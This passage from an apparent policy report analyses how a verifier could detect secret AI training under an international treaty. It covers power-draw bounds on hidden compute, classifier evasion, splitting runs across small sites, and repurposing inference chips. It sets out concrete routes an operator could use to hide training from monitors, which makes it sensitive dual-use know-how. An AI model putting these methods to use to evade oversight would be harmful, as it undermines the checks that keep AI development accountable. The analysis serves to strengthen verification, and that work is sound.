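The detection rates reported so far come from tests in which the operator could change the computation but not the instrument that recorded it. A government that owns the chips, writes the software and guards the building may be able to change both. A verifier therefore has to work out which results would hold against such an operator, and how much training could still go undetected.

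### Who controls the software, the chip and the sensor

Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures hold for a cloud customer, but when the operator owns the machines, the figures depend on the chip readings being protected. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the hardware and software to protect them don't exist yet. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is the nearest substitute, but researchers have broken it at low cost, and NVIDIA doesn't promise protection against advanced physical attacks.

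With an external sensor, the verifier has to trust the sensor and everything between it and the chips instead.

| What the operator controls | Results that still apply | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Its own programs, on rented chips | Rahman and Tajdari's classifier | An honest cloud company |
| All the software, on its own chips | The same classifier, in principle | Chips that can't forge their readings |
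| The software and the chips | The current probe and the site power meter | A sensor the operator can't tamper with and, for Kimpson's monitor, honest reference recordings |
| The software, the chips and any sensor on site | Timed puzzles sent from outside | Nothing inside the building, but nobody knows the error rates |

Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues studied the last case in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle over a network and times the answer, which arrives late if the chip is busy with something else. Three kinds of puzzle occupy the arithmetic units. A fourth fills most of the chip's memory with random data and checks at random moments that the data is still there. On an H100, they stored 60 GB this way. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead. A language model with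 72 billion weights didn't fit beside the data, and the delay revealed the model.

These puzzles show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but that alone does not show that it is training. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic signs of use and give no detection or false-alarm rates. Their identity check confirms only the GPU model, so another chip of the same model could answer instead. The memory test hardly slows other work, but it leaves an H100 with 20 GB of free memory, which would also rule out much permitted inference. If the operator controls everything, the verifier can therefore keep chips occupied but can do little to monitor them.

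Human sources are harder to fake than sensor readings. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (security features in chips, network taps and external sensors), and the other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, so faking the sensor readings at a big site would probably take many accomplices, though it is unclear how many of them would talk. Staff and spies may also reveal a data center that the verifier doesn't know about and so has no sensors at.

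### The computing a power meter can't rule out

A verifier doesn't need to recognize training if it can show that the chips had no capacity left for it. Scher and Thiergart describe this accounting approach, but even an honest operator's declared work may not match what its chips did. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues add that a chip may run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, depending on the job. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator manages only 40%, a fifth of the operator's chip-hours will look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the operator reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with payment.

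Power looks like a way around this, since every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues worked out how far it goes. They assume a perfect meter that nobody can forge. They also assume that the declared work really ran, which a meter can't confirm and a rerun would have to. Then they look for the largest amount of hidden computing that would leave the total energy consistent with an honest operator. They call it β and measure it as a share of what the chip could do at full speed over the same period, in the number format of the declared work:

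β(h) = min[β_en(h), (1 − h)γ]

Here *h* is the share of the chip's full-speed capacity that the declared work takes up, so 1 − *h* is the share of time left over. The capacity ratio γ is the chip's peak speed in the format of the hidden work divided by its peak speed in the declared format. On an A100, γ is 2 if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers. The hidden work has to fit into the spare time, which gives the limit (1 − *h*)γ. It also has to fit into the spare energy, which gives the other limit:

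β_en(h) = h × (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + ΔE₀ / (r_cov × C_max)

r_hi and r_lo are the most and the least energy that a declared operation might use, and r_cov is the least that a hidden one might use. ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about energy used for anything except arithmetic, such as leakage and idling. C_max is the number of operations the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. When the operator declares more work, the uncertainty about that work's energy use grows, which raises the energy limit on hidden work, but less time is left for hidden work, which lowers the time limit.

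Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100 chips. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), an 8-bit hidden operation used as little as 0.51, and the overhead was uncertain by 41 watts. The chip's peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the declared work takes up 42% of that, or 131 trillion operations per second, it needs between 144 and 287 watts. The verifier can't tell how much it actually used, so up to 143 watts, plus the 41 watts of uncertain overhead, might have gone to hidden work. At 0.51 picojoules each, 184 watts is enough for about 360 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit speed. The time limit gives the same answer, because running at double speed for the remaining 58% of the time also gives 1.16. For any other value of *h*, one of the two limits is lower, so 1.16 is the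 worst case.

A verifier who relies on the meter and the declared number format can't rule out a whole chip's worth of hidden work. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls to 0.66 of a chip's worth. Kimpson and colleagues think frontier training probably does need 16-bit numbers, because they don't consider 8-bit pretraining a viable route to a capable model.

The formula may overestimate how much an operator could hide, because it sets every uncertain quantity to the value that suits the operator best, and perhaps no real job can match all those values at once. To find out how much of the gap an operator could use, the researchers compared pairs of runs that drew nearly the same energy, one with only declared work and one that also included hidden work. The meter test accepted up to 0.41 of a chip's capacity in hidden work, at a point where the formula allows 0.72.

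Those hidden operations used only 0.54 picojoules each, though, about a fifth of what 8-bit language-model computation used per operation in a separate experiment. The operations that use the least energy on a chip are multiplications by zero, which do no training. So the 0.41 result proves that a meter can't count operations, but it is weaker evidence that 0.41 of a chip could train a model undetected. Changing only the energy per operation in the formula, to match the language-model computation, gives a worst case of about 0.40, which is much better than 1.16 but still a lot of computing.

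### What narrows the gap

The verifier can lower the bound by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of this table adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst case for hidden work, as a share of declared-format capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 |
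| How much energy the declared work should use, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model computation measured | 0.071 |
| The chip held a job in memory throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work may not reproduce its original energy use, because the energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, which rises with its clock speed. A power meter shows neither. Without knowing the operator's clock speed, the rerun may be off by a factor of about 1.5, and the worst case stays near 1. The chip could report its clock speed through a trusted channel, the site could lock the clocks, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the frequency, but no verifier can use any of these methods today.

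The 0.34 figure also depends on the verifier's chips using nearly the same energy as the operator's. Measurements on four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, but the researchers didn't compare different kinds of chip. With a larger mismatch of 0.2 picojoules per operation, which might occur between manufacturers, the figure rises to about 0.54.

A rerun has to reproduce the declared work closely, or the operator could substitute a version that uses less compute and use the savings for hidden training. This seems achievable for inference, since *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) and the tests on LessWrong both report exact reproducibility under known settings.

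The steps to 0.071 and 0.059 rest on assumptions about what the operator would do. The language-model figure comes from two versions of a single layer of a 6.9-billion-weight model, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other useful computation might need fewer resources. The 0.059 figure therefore describes a favorable case, and writing it into a treaty as a guarantee would be a mistake. However, about 70% of what remains is uncertainty about overhead, and a trusted measurement of it would lower the worst case to 0.030.

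### From one chip to a fleet

Agreements limit the number of operations, but β is a share of the operator's computing capacity. A fleet of 10,000 A100 chips could do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days at peak 16-bit speed. The table multiplies this total by each value of β and compares the result with two thresholds from earlier sections, the 10²⁴ training limit in the draft treaty and the 10²⁶ threshold in the former US executive order.

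| Hidden share of capacity | Hidden operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 3 days | 11 months |
| 0.66 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 days | 18 months |
| 0.41 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| 0.059 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 9 weeks | 17 years |

These are rough upper estimates. They are based on peak speeds that real training rarely gets near, and they treat small fractions of time on 10,000 chips as equivalent to one efficient training cluster. Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a whole facility, because the operator can spread the declared work unevenly across chips and nobody has worked out which distribution would hide the most training. The measurements also come from a single chip model.

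Even so, the pattern is probably right. Power accounting with a great deal of extra information could make a hidden 10²⁶ run impractically slow at a site this size, but not a hidden 10²⁴ run. With ten times as many chips, every run would take a tenth as long. Scher and Thiergart's target, that a forbidden run should take more than a hundred times as long as it would on the whole fleet, would require a hidden share below 1%. At a share of 5.9%, the run takes about 17 times as long.

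The hidden work would also have to evade detectors of training's rhythm. In the site-level simulations, the disguise that most often escaped detection needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. If an operator needed that extra computing as well, a 17-fold delay would become about 33-fold. Nobody has tested the two constraints together.

### False alarms across 10,000 chips

False alarms also add up across a fleet. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a false-alarm rate of 3.06% on 30-second windows, and each chip produces 2,880 windows a day. If 10,000 chips do only permitted work, the verifier receives about 880,000 false flags a day. The verifier can therefore treat each flag only as a small piece of evidence to combine with others.

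If the classifier's mistakes are independent, adding up its flags over a day can reveal training with near certainty, even when it misses more than half of the windows. A chip doing only permitted computing would get about 88 flags a day and would almost never reach 150. Against unfamiliar disguises, the classifier's worst average result was to miss 57% of windows. At that rate, a chip that trained all day would still get more than 1,200 flags.

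The classifier's mistakes probably aren't independent, because if it misreads a job once, it will tend to misread it every time. In the extreme case, 3.06% of honest chips run jobs that always look like training, and those 306 chips would stay under suspicion however long the verifier watched. Kimpson's test on new recordings was closer to this case, since the classifier trained on examples of disguised training flagged every window of ordinary prefill. For such jobs, the verifier needs other evidence, like a rerun of the declared work.

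Kimpson and colleagues' site-level tracker accumulates evidence more formally, by keeping a running product of evidence values and raising an alarm when it reaches 1,000. If honest observations are independent, the chance that an honest site ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. A verifier who kept a separate product for each of 10,000 chips would have to allow for about ten false alarms. Raising the threshold to a million would cut the chance of even one false alarm in the whole fleet to 1% or less. This would take only modestly more evidence, since nine observations in a row that only 1% of honest ones would match are enough to pass a million, compared with five for 1,000.

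The guarantee weakens if something at the site, such as a permitted job with a steady rhythm, raises the scores for weeks at a time. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from each facility's own recordings, which brings back the problem of making sure those recordings contain no training.

### Disguises that nobody has tested

Accumulating evidence does not help if the detector flags disguised training no more often than permitted computing. Whether such a disguise exists is the hardest thing to estimate, because researchers can only test the disguises they think of.

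Even if Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families of concealment were a random sample of everything an operator might try, and a classifier caught all 20 without having seen them, up to 14% of possible methods could still defeat it, at 95% confidence. The sample isn't random, because the same people invented the disguises and built the classifier, and an operator needs only one method that works. The average of 92% over unfamiliar families is therefore a poor guide to what a determined operator would achieve.

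The five rounds of Rahman and Tajdari's experiment offer a better guide. The usual figure for an unfamiliar family of disguises comes from a classifier that had already learned from other disguises in the same round. They also tested each new batch against the previous round's classifier, which is closer to the position of a verifier facing a new kind of disguise. Detection was 20 to 95% in the second round and 48 to 57% in the third. In the fourth, it was 83 to 100% on one chip and 71 to 100% on several. In the fifth, when the operator could study the classifier, it ranged from 6 to 100%. The improvement up to the fourth round is encouraging, but it may be due as much to the researchers running out of ideas as to the classifier having fewer weaknesses.

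Many ways of hiding training remain untested. Rahman and Tajdari wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard AI library, and leave open what an operator could do with custom low-level code. Kimpson and colleagues tested their site-level disguises one at a time, though an operator could combine them, and left out training that doesn't synchronize at every step. Both groups reasonably call for further research, but a government that found a good way to hide training would have no reason to publish it.

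Rahman and Tajdari reply that it hardly matters which disguise an operator invents. Training has to compute gradients and update weights, and an operator can hide that only by adding other work, slowing down or learning less from each token. They conclude that hiding training is not economically viable at frontier scale. The slowdowns and extra computing measured in the other studies support their view that it is expensive.

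This is a good argument, and it covers even methods that nobody has thought of, but it only establishes that hiding training carries some penalty. The measured penalties come from the same known disguises as the detection rates, so a new method could have a smaller penalty as well as being harder to catch. The only penalty of the most successful site-level disguise was poorer learning, and nobody knows whether that penalty would be as large for a frontier model. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter wouldn't slow training either. It would only require money for the equipment and waste some energy.

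The extra computing needed to hide a run also shrinks with the size of the run. Doubling the 7 to 8 million chip-hours of the LLaMA-3 70B example would occupy a very large cluster for weeks longer and give inspectors more time to notice. But 160 H100 chips could finish a post-training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP in about a week, and having to spend two weeks instead would hardly deter an operator.

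## Adding up training that is split across sites

The estimates so far assume that the verifier knows which chips to watch. But an operator can divide a training run into parts that are each too small to require reporting or monitoring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transaction into smaller ones to avoid money-laundering checks. To enforce a limit on training, the verifier then has to find the parts, recognize them as training and work out that they belong together.

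### Three ways to divide a run

The simplest way to split a training run is to train on one cloud account, save the weights, and continue from them on another account or with another company. Developers routinely restart from saved weights because chips fail. Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Splitting a run this way therefore loses almost no efficiency, and each job looks like ordinary training. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a hundred consecutive jobs, each just too small to need approval, would add up to almost 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for a single run.

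A developer can also split one run among several large data centers, which some companies do openly because no single location can supply enough power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained this way. According to *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, Google grouped its chips for Gemini into blocks of 4,096 and trained across several sites. Nobody can hide sites of this size, so the verifier only has to show that they are working on the same model. The shared power rhythm described earlier would help, but sites that synchronize rarely would lose much of it and keep only their individual rhythms.

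The third form spreads a run over many small sites. Kryś and colleagues distinguish "distributed" training, which one organization coordinates, from "decentralised" training, in which a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge. A government evading a treaty would probably use small sites but keep central control. A volunteer project, however, may have no single operator to hold responsible under an agreement.

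### How distant sites train one model

Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, which takes less than a second in a data center but far too long over the internet. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agora* that one exchange for a model with billions of weights would take tens of minutes over a home connection.

Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer and smaller. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each of *M* sites starts with the same weights, θ, and takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. Site *m* ends up with slightly different weights, θ*ₘ*, and sends the difference. The sites then average the differences,

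Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ*ₘ* − θ),

and all move their shared weights in the direction of the average, with some momentum from earlier rounds. They start the next round from identical weights, having communicated once in *H* steps.

Compression makes each message smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72.7 billion weights in rounds of 30 steps. After each round, each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the weights, rounded to two bits each. It saved the changes it left out and added most of them to the next round, so small changes were mostly delayed rather than lost. Each message was 146 times smaller than a full set of changes. In ordinary training, each copy of this model would have to share about 290 GB of gradients at every step. Here, a site sent about 2 GB every 30 steps, which is more than 4,000 times less data over the same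 number of steps.

Sites don't have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes training on eight groups of Google chips, each working at its own pace while a central program averaged whatever updates had arrived. The resulting models, with up to 9 billion weights, matched conventionally trained ones while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also worked with two generations of chip in one run and kept going when groups dropped out. A verifier who shuts down one site might therefore not stop the training.

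### What the separation costs

Sites spend some of their time communicating. In the Covenant run, they computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, a smaller internet run from 2024, the figure was about 82%.

The larger loss is in learning. While the sites work alone, their copies of the model drift apart, and the average of several good sets of weights can be worse than any one of them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models the share of computing that remains useful as a product of three factors:

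η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

For the runs Rahman considers, the factor for rare synchronization, η_H, is 0.90 to 0.98, and the factor for compression, η_comp, is about 0.99. The factor for drift between copies, η_rep, ranges from 0.15 to 0.90, falling as the number of copies grows and rising with model size. If η_H is 0.91 and η_rep is 0.5, η is 0.45, and the operator needs more than twice as much computing as it would in one data center.

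Small sites also limit the size of the model, because each site normally has to hold a full copy of it. A model too small for its training budget processes far more text than it can use well. Avraham and colleagues avoided this limit by splitting the model into seven parts and giving each machine only one. The machines then had to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the researchers compressed those results about a hundredfold. Their system was 63% as efficient as a data center with H100 chips.

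### How large these runs have become

Rahman's May 2026 paper lists Covenant-72B as the largest published run that used DiLoCo-type methods. The table compares it with three other public runs conducted over the internet. The FLOP figures are based on six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100 chips each |
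| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Selected contributors |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 sites at a time, with at least 8 B200 chips each |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer chips |

The largest of these runs, Covenant-72B, used about half the computation the draft treaty allows and a thirteenth of what LLaMA-3 70B needed. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't controlled because the models learned from different data. Still, a loose group of contributors roughly matched a leading open model about three years after its release, which suggests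 that the method works at this size but is far from the frontier.

*Agora* describes the training of Pluralis-8B, which used much less computing than Covenant-72B and ran on worse equipment. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, but the model still learned nearly as well as a reference model trained in one place. An agreement that tracks only data-center chips would miss most of the machines in a run like this. Such runs are small for now; Pluralis-8B used about a fortieth of the draft treaty's limit.

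### Why the two thresholds have to match

An agreement that limits training usually needs both a FLOP limit for training runs and a size above which operators must register their machines. Drafters have to choose the two together, because the registration threshold determines how much training an unregistered site can do.

The draft treaty would register any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together can perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 16-bit format. At 40% of that speed, 16 H100s deliver about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. One unregistered site could therefore exceed the treaty's limit for post-training, 10²³ FLOP, in six months without splitting anything. Reaching 10²⁴ would take five years at one site, or one year at five sites if splitting cost nothing. (The two years mentioned earlier for 10²⁴ correspond to full speed in the 16-bit format, or half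 speed in the faster 8-bit format.)

The number of sites an operator needs to reach the training limit without registering any of them is the limit divided by what one unregistered site can usefully contribute. Raising the registration threshold tenfold cuts that number to a tenth. The thresholds in the former US executive order were badly matched. It required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster just below that speed, running at 40% of capacity, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The developer would still have had to report the run, but the government would have had no list of machines to check the report against.

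The calculation also depends on how long an operator is willing to wait. Rahman uses a formula from the research group Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

T = 1/(*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. When all three rates are high, a run that starts later with better tools overtakes a long one. At current rates, *T* is about four and a half months. If the draft treaty slowed growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, as Rahman assumes, *T* would be about two years. A successful treaty would therefore give an operator more time to train at small sites.

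Seferis and Fist consider a scheme effectively safe if it forces a developer to take three years or more to train a model, because the frontier will have advanced by then. That is reasonable for domestic regulation in a fast-moving field. But if a treaty stops the frontier from advancing, a forbidden model that took three years to train might be more capable than every permitted one, so a treaty needs a lower registration threshold than a reporting law does.

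Rahman's simulations suggest that sites below every proposed registration threshold could together exceed the compute limits in the draft treaty, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and colleagues, and presents the result as a reason to amend their draft treaty.

The conclusion is firmest for the smaller limits. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. The simulation also assumes the operator never runs out of good new text, which may not be true even of leading companies. The FLOP total overstates how good the model would be. Rahman estimates that a split run worth 10²⁶ FLOP after allowing for the losses from separation would produce a model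 only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, mainly because small sites can't hold a large enough model.

### Linking the pieces

Seferis and Fist are more optimistic, because they consider a developer that rents its chips. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that each knows its customers, and that the companies will share information with one another or with a regulator. Each company would compare every job with three thresholds, for total operations, speed, and bandwidth between machines. A job above all three would count as training, and a job above only one or two as potential training. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10²⁴, so that the system also catches fairly small pieces of a split training run.

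The system then adds up each customer's flagged jobs. It combines consecutive jobs, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal limit, inspectors investigate. Seferis and Fist argue that operators can't evade this by disguising a training job, because they can add fake activity to it but can't reduce the computing, speed or bandwidth it needs.

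That argument holds well for total computing but not for bandwidth, which low-communication training greatly reduces. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if sites could train while exchanging almost no data. It would also work poorly if developers could split a run into a hundred equal jobs, because the total excludes jobs below all three thresholds.

The scheme depends on each host classifying its own workloads correctly, because the later steps only add up what the hosts have flagged. If the hosts miss half the pieces of a run, its total will be half the true figure. False alarms also add up. Suppose a customer uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for ordinary inference, and the hosts mistake 3% of it for training, which is about the false-alarm rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. The customer's training total would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft treaty allows.

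The three thresholds avoid missing large jobs by flagging almost every large workload. A chat service that keeps 1,000 H100 chips busy at 40% of full speed would pass 10²⁴ operations in about a month and count as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect few customers of that size. But more than a billion people now use AI, so inspectors would spend much of their time on legitimate inference unless hosts had a better way to recognize it.

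Ansari describes an alternative that doesn't require classifying workloads. Under this proposal, cloud companies would track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without examining the customer's code. This would limit how much computing a customer could use unnoticed, but it would treat inference and training alike, whereas an agreement that permits inference is meant to treat them differently.

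Researchers also disagree about whether data traffic would reveal a split run. Seferis and Fist expect it to, since a training job normally sends nothing to the outside world and even a thousandth of the usual data exchange would be large and regular. Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic nearly useless, because most of it is encrypted and a small site needs no more bandwidth than a household connection provides. They are considering different observers. A cloud company that already suspects a job of being training can ask why it sends out 2 GB every 20 minutes, whereas an internet provider knows only that an address sends encrypted data. Traffic is useful for linking jobs that a host has already identified as training, but it is a poor way to find training.

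Adding up jobs also requires knowing who is behind them. Ansari describes rules that would make cloud companies verify a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose, much as banks do. Each company can run these checks on its own, but a customer can still split its work across several companies or countries. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to keep up with low-communication training.

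Shavit's scheme for checking saved weights can also link the parts of a run that passes from one site to the next. If a training transcript starts from already trained weights, an earlier run must exist, and the verifier can ask for that run's transcript too. This works only if the later job runs on monitored chips.

### Finding small sites

When the operator owns the chips and hasn't registered them, there is no host to classify the workloads. Rahman rates the remaining measures separately against private groups and states.

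| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limiting internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |

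A registry records who owns each chip and where it goes. It works particularly well against split runs because they waste computing, so the operator has to obtain more chips unnoticed. Its weak point is the large number of chips already sold. Chips could prove their location by answering timed signals from nearby servers, since no reply can travel faster than light, but many existing chips can't be upgraded to do this. Low-communication training can combine different types of chip, so an operator could also push a run over the limit by adding old, untracked chips to a registered cluster.

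The memory limit covers sites that the draft treaty misses because it measures only speed. Some chips have far more memory for their speed than an H100, so a site below the speed threshold can still hold a large model. Rahman proposes that operators also register any site with more than 1,280 GB of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives a figure of about 16 bytes per weight, so this is enough memory to train a model with about 80 billion weights. Rahman estimates that the limit would force an operator to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half.

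Rahman expects the limit to affect few honest users, but this may change. By the same paper's figures, a standard server with eight NVIDIA chips of the B200 generation has 1,536 GB of memory and the speed of about 18 H100s. It would exceed both thresholds, as would the equipment of every contributor to Covenant-72B. Drafters would have to either require ordinary servers to be registered or raise the thresholds and so allow more training at unregistered sites.

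Splitting training across more sites makes it more likely that a whistleblower or inspector will expose it. Suppose each site has a 2% chance per year of being reported by an employee or found by an inspector. If these chances are independent, the verifier has an 18% chance of learning about at least one of 10 sites within a year, and a 64% chance with 50 sites. A low registration threshold therefore helps even if operators avoid registering by keeping each site below it, because they then need more sites and more people.

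The 2% is only an illustration, and a government could push the real figure close to zero by placing sites on military bases and punishing anyone who talks. Rahman suggests following a US program that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty, but such offers hardly reach staff working for a foreign state. Inspections have a better precedent between rivals. Under their last arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each make 18 visits a year to the other's nuclear sites. Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites in a network at the same time, because a training run that can tolerate losing sites would continue after inspectors closed one.

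## Permitting inference by limiting the hardware

A verifier could limit the hardware so that an operator can run models freely but would take years to train a large one. Inspectors would then check equipment, which changes rarely. The methods described so far instead try to establish what machines are doing, which can change every second. One option is to supply chips that are good only at inference. Another is to keep ordinary chips but allow only very slow links between small groups of them. To meet the target that Scher and Thiergart set for hostile governments, either option would have to make forbidden training about a hundred times slower.

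### What an inference chip leaves out

Training and inference rely on the same basic operation, multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers). According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of chip designs, training also needs operations for the backward pass and the weight update, more memory, more accurate arithmetic, and links that work across many chips.

| Feature | What inference needs | What training adds |
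|---|---|---|
| Memory | Fast access to weights and stored results | About eight times as much space per weight |
| Number formats | Often 8 bits or fewer | Usually 16 bits, because rounding would erase small weight changes |
| Links | Fast among the chips that share one copy of the model | Fast among all the copies |
| Software | Forward pass only | Backward pass and weight update |

Designers of inference chips mostly compete on memory speed because it limits decode speed. They therefore put more fast memory on the chip itself, as Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

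Training and inference chips can be very similar. In April 2026, Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports that 9,600 of the training chips share two petabytes of memory, or about 210 GB each. The inference chip has 288 GB. Google also doubled the speed of the inference chip's links, because each copy of the largest models is spread over many chips. A full group of 1,152 inference chips has about 330 terabytes of memory, about thirty times what is needed to train a model with 671 billion weights. Both chips support PyTorch, and Vahdat writes that both "can run various workloads".

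Memory and links are therefore a poor basis for legal limits. Number formats look more promising. Patel and Singh describe methods that store a finished model's weights in three or four bits with little loss of accuracy, so a chip restricted to 4-bit arithmetic might run models acceptably but train them badly. However, an operator can combine low-precision operations to do more precise arithmetic. The textbook method replaces one 16-bit multiplication with sixteen 4-bit ones, a large increase in work but well short of a hundredfold.

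### What was on sale in late 2026

Chipmakers have commercial reasons to specialize. Positron, which makes low-power inference servers, estimates that inference is two-thirds of AI workloads (Knight 2026, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*). Trainium3SR, a system Amazon announced on December 1, 2026, uses Amazon's existing training chip for prefill and a new chip with fast built-in memory for decode. The pair reportedly generates up to 2,200 tokens per second on one of Amazon's models, compared with 400 for the training chip alone (Dotson 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*).

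The table also draws on Google Cloud's product page *Tensor Processing Units*; Roach (2026), *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*; and the WebWire press release *Qualcomm and Cirrascale Collaborate to Advance Next-Generation, Energy-Efficient AI Inference*.

| Product | Use its maker describes | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | Large-scale training and inference | Generally available |
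| Google TPU 8i | Inference and post-training | Announced, "coming soon" |
| Google TPU 8tx | Confidential inference and small-scale training | Announced, "coming soon" |
| Amazon Trainium3SR | Faster inference, using a training chip for prefill | Limited preview |
| Qualcomm Dragonfly AI200 | Inference | Evaluation by selected customers |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Inference | OpenAI's own use only |
| Positron servers | Inference | Marketed to data-center operators |

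An agreement that exempted every product sold for inference would exempt several that their makers also recommend for training. The exemption would also leave out most existing chips. Patel and Singh estimate that general-purpose GPUs, which do both training and inference, account for roughly 80% of AI chip revenue.

### Whether inference chips can be made to train

The backward pass is hard to exclude because it consists largely of the same multiplications as the forward pass. In the forward pass, a layer turns its inputs *X* into outputs *Y* = *XW*, where *W* is the table of weights. If d*Y* is how much the error changes with each output, the layer's gradients are

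d*W* = *X*ᵀ d*Y* and d*X* = d*Y* *W*ᵀ,

where ᵀ means a table with its rows and columns swapped. A chip that can multiply any two tables for inference can compute both gradients.

*Mutable Inference* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that an inference chip would need little extra hardware to support learning. The paper studies models that keep learning from a long document while reading it, so that some of the weights store what the model has read. On Amazon's Inferentia2, an inference chip, the matrix units were busy for only 27% of the time during a forward pass. The researchers then modeled a chip similar to Google's TPU v5e and found that the matrix work for learning would fit into a third of the idle time. The bottleneck was a smaller unit for other arithmetic, because learning would need about twice that unit's spare capacity. Adding circuits that took up 1.5% of the core's area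 removed the bottleneck, and the chip could learn without slowing its predictions.

An operator wouldn't necessarily need the new circuits. Across nine models, the modified design was only 1.6 times as fast as alternating between predicting and learning, so doing without it seems to slow the work by closer to twofold than a hundredfold. The training was modest, though, and the main example updated only the last eight of the 32 layers in a model with 3 billion weights. The design also exists only in simulation and circuit plans. Pretraining a frontier model would also need sufficient memory and links.

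The study also suggests that the market may move away from inference-only chips. If models start handling long documents by updating their weights, customers will want inference chips that do this well, and a ban on weight updates would prohibit an ordinary way of answering questions.

Scher and Thiergart include inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development has to start early. That is reasonable because new designs take years to reach data centers, but the chips now on sale are not a substitute for inference-only designs.

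### Slowing chosen work inside a chip

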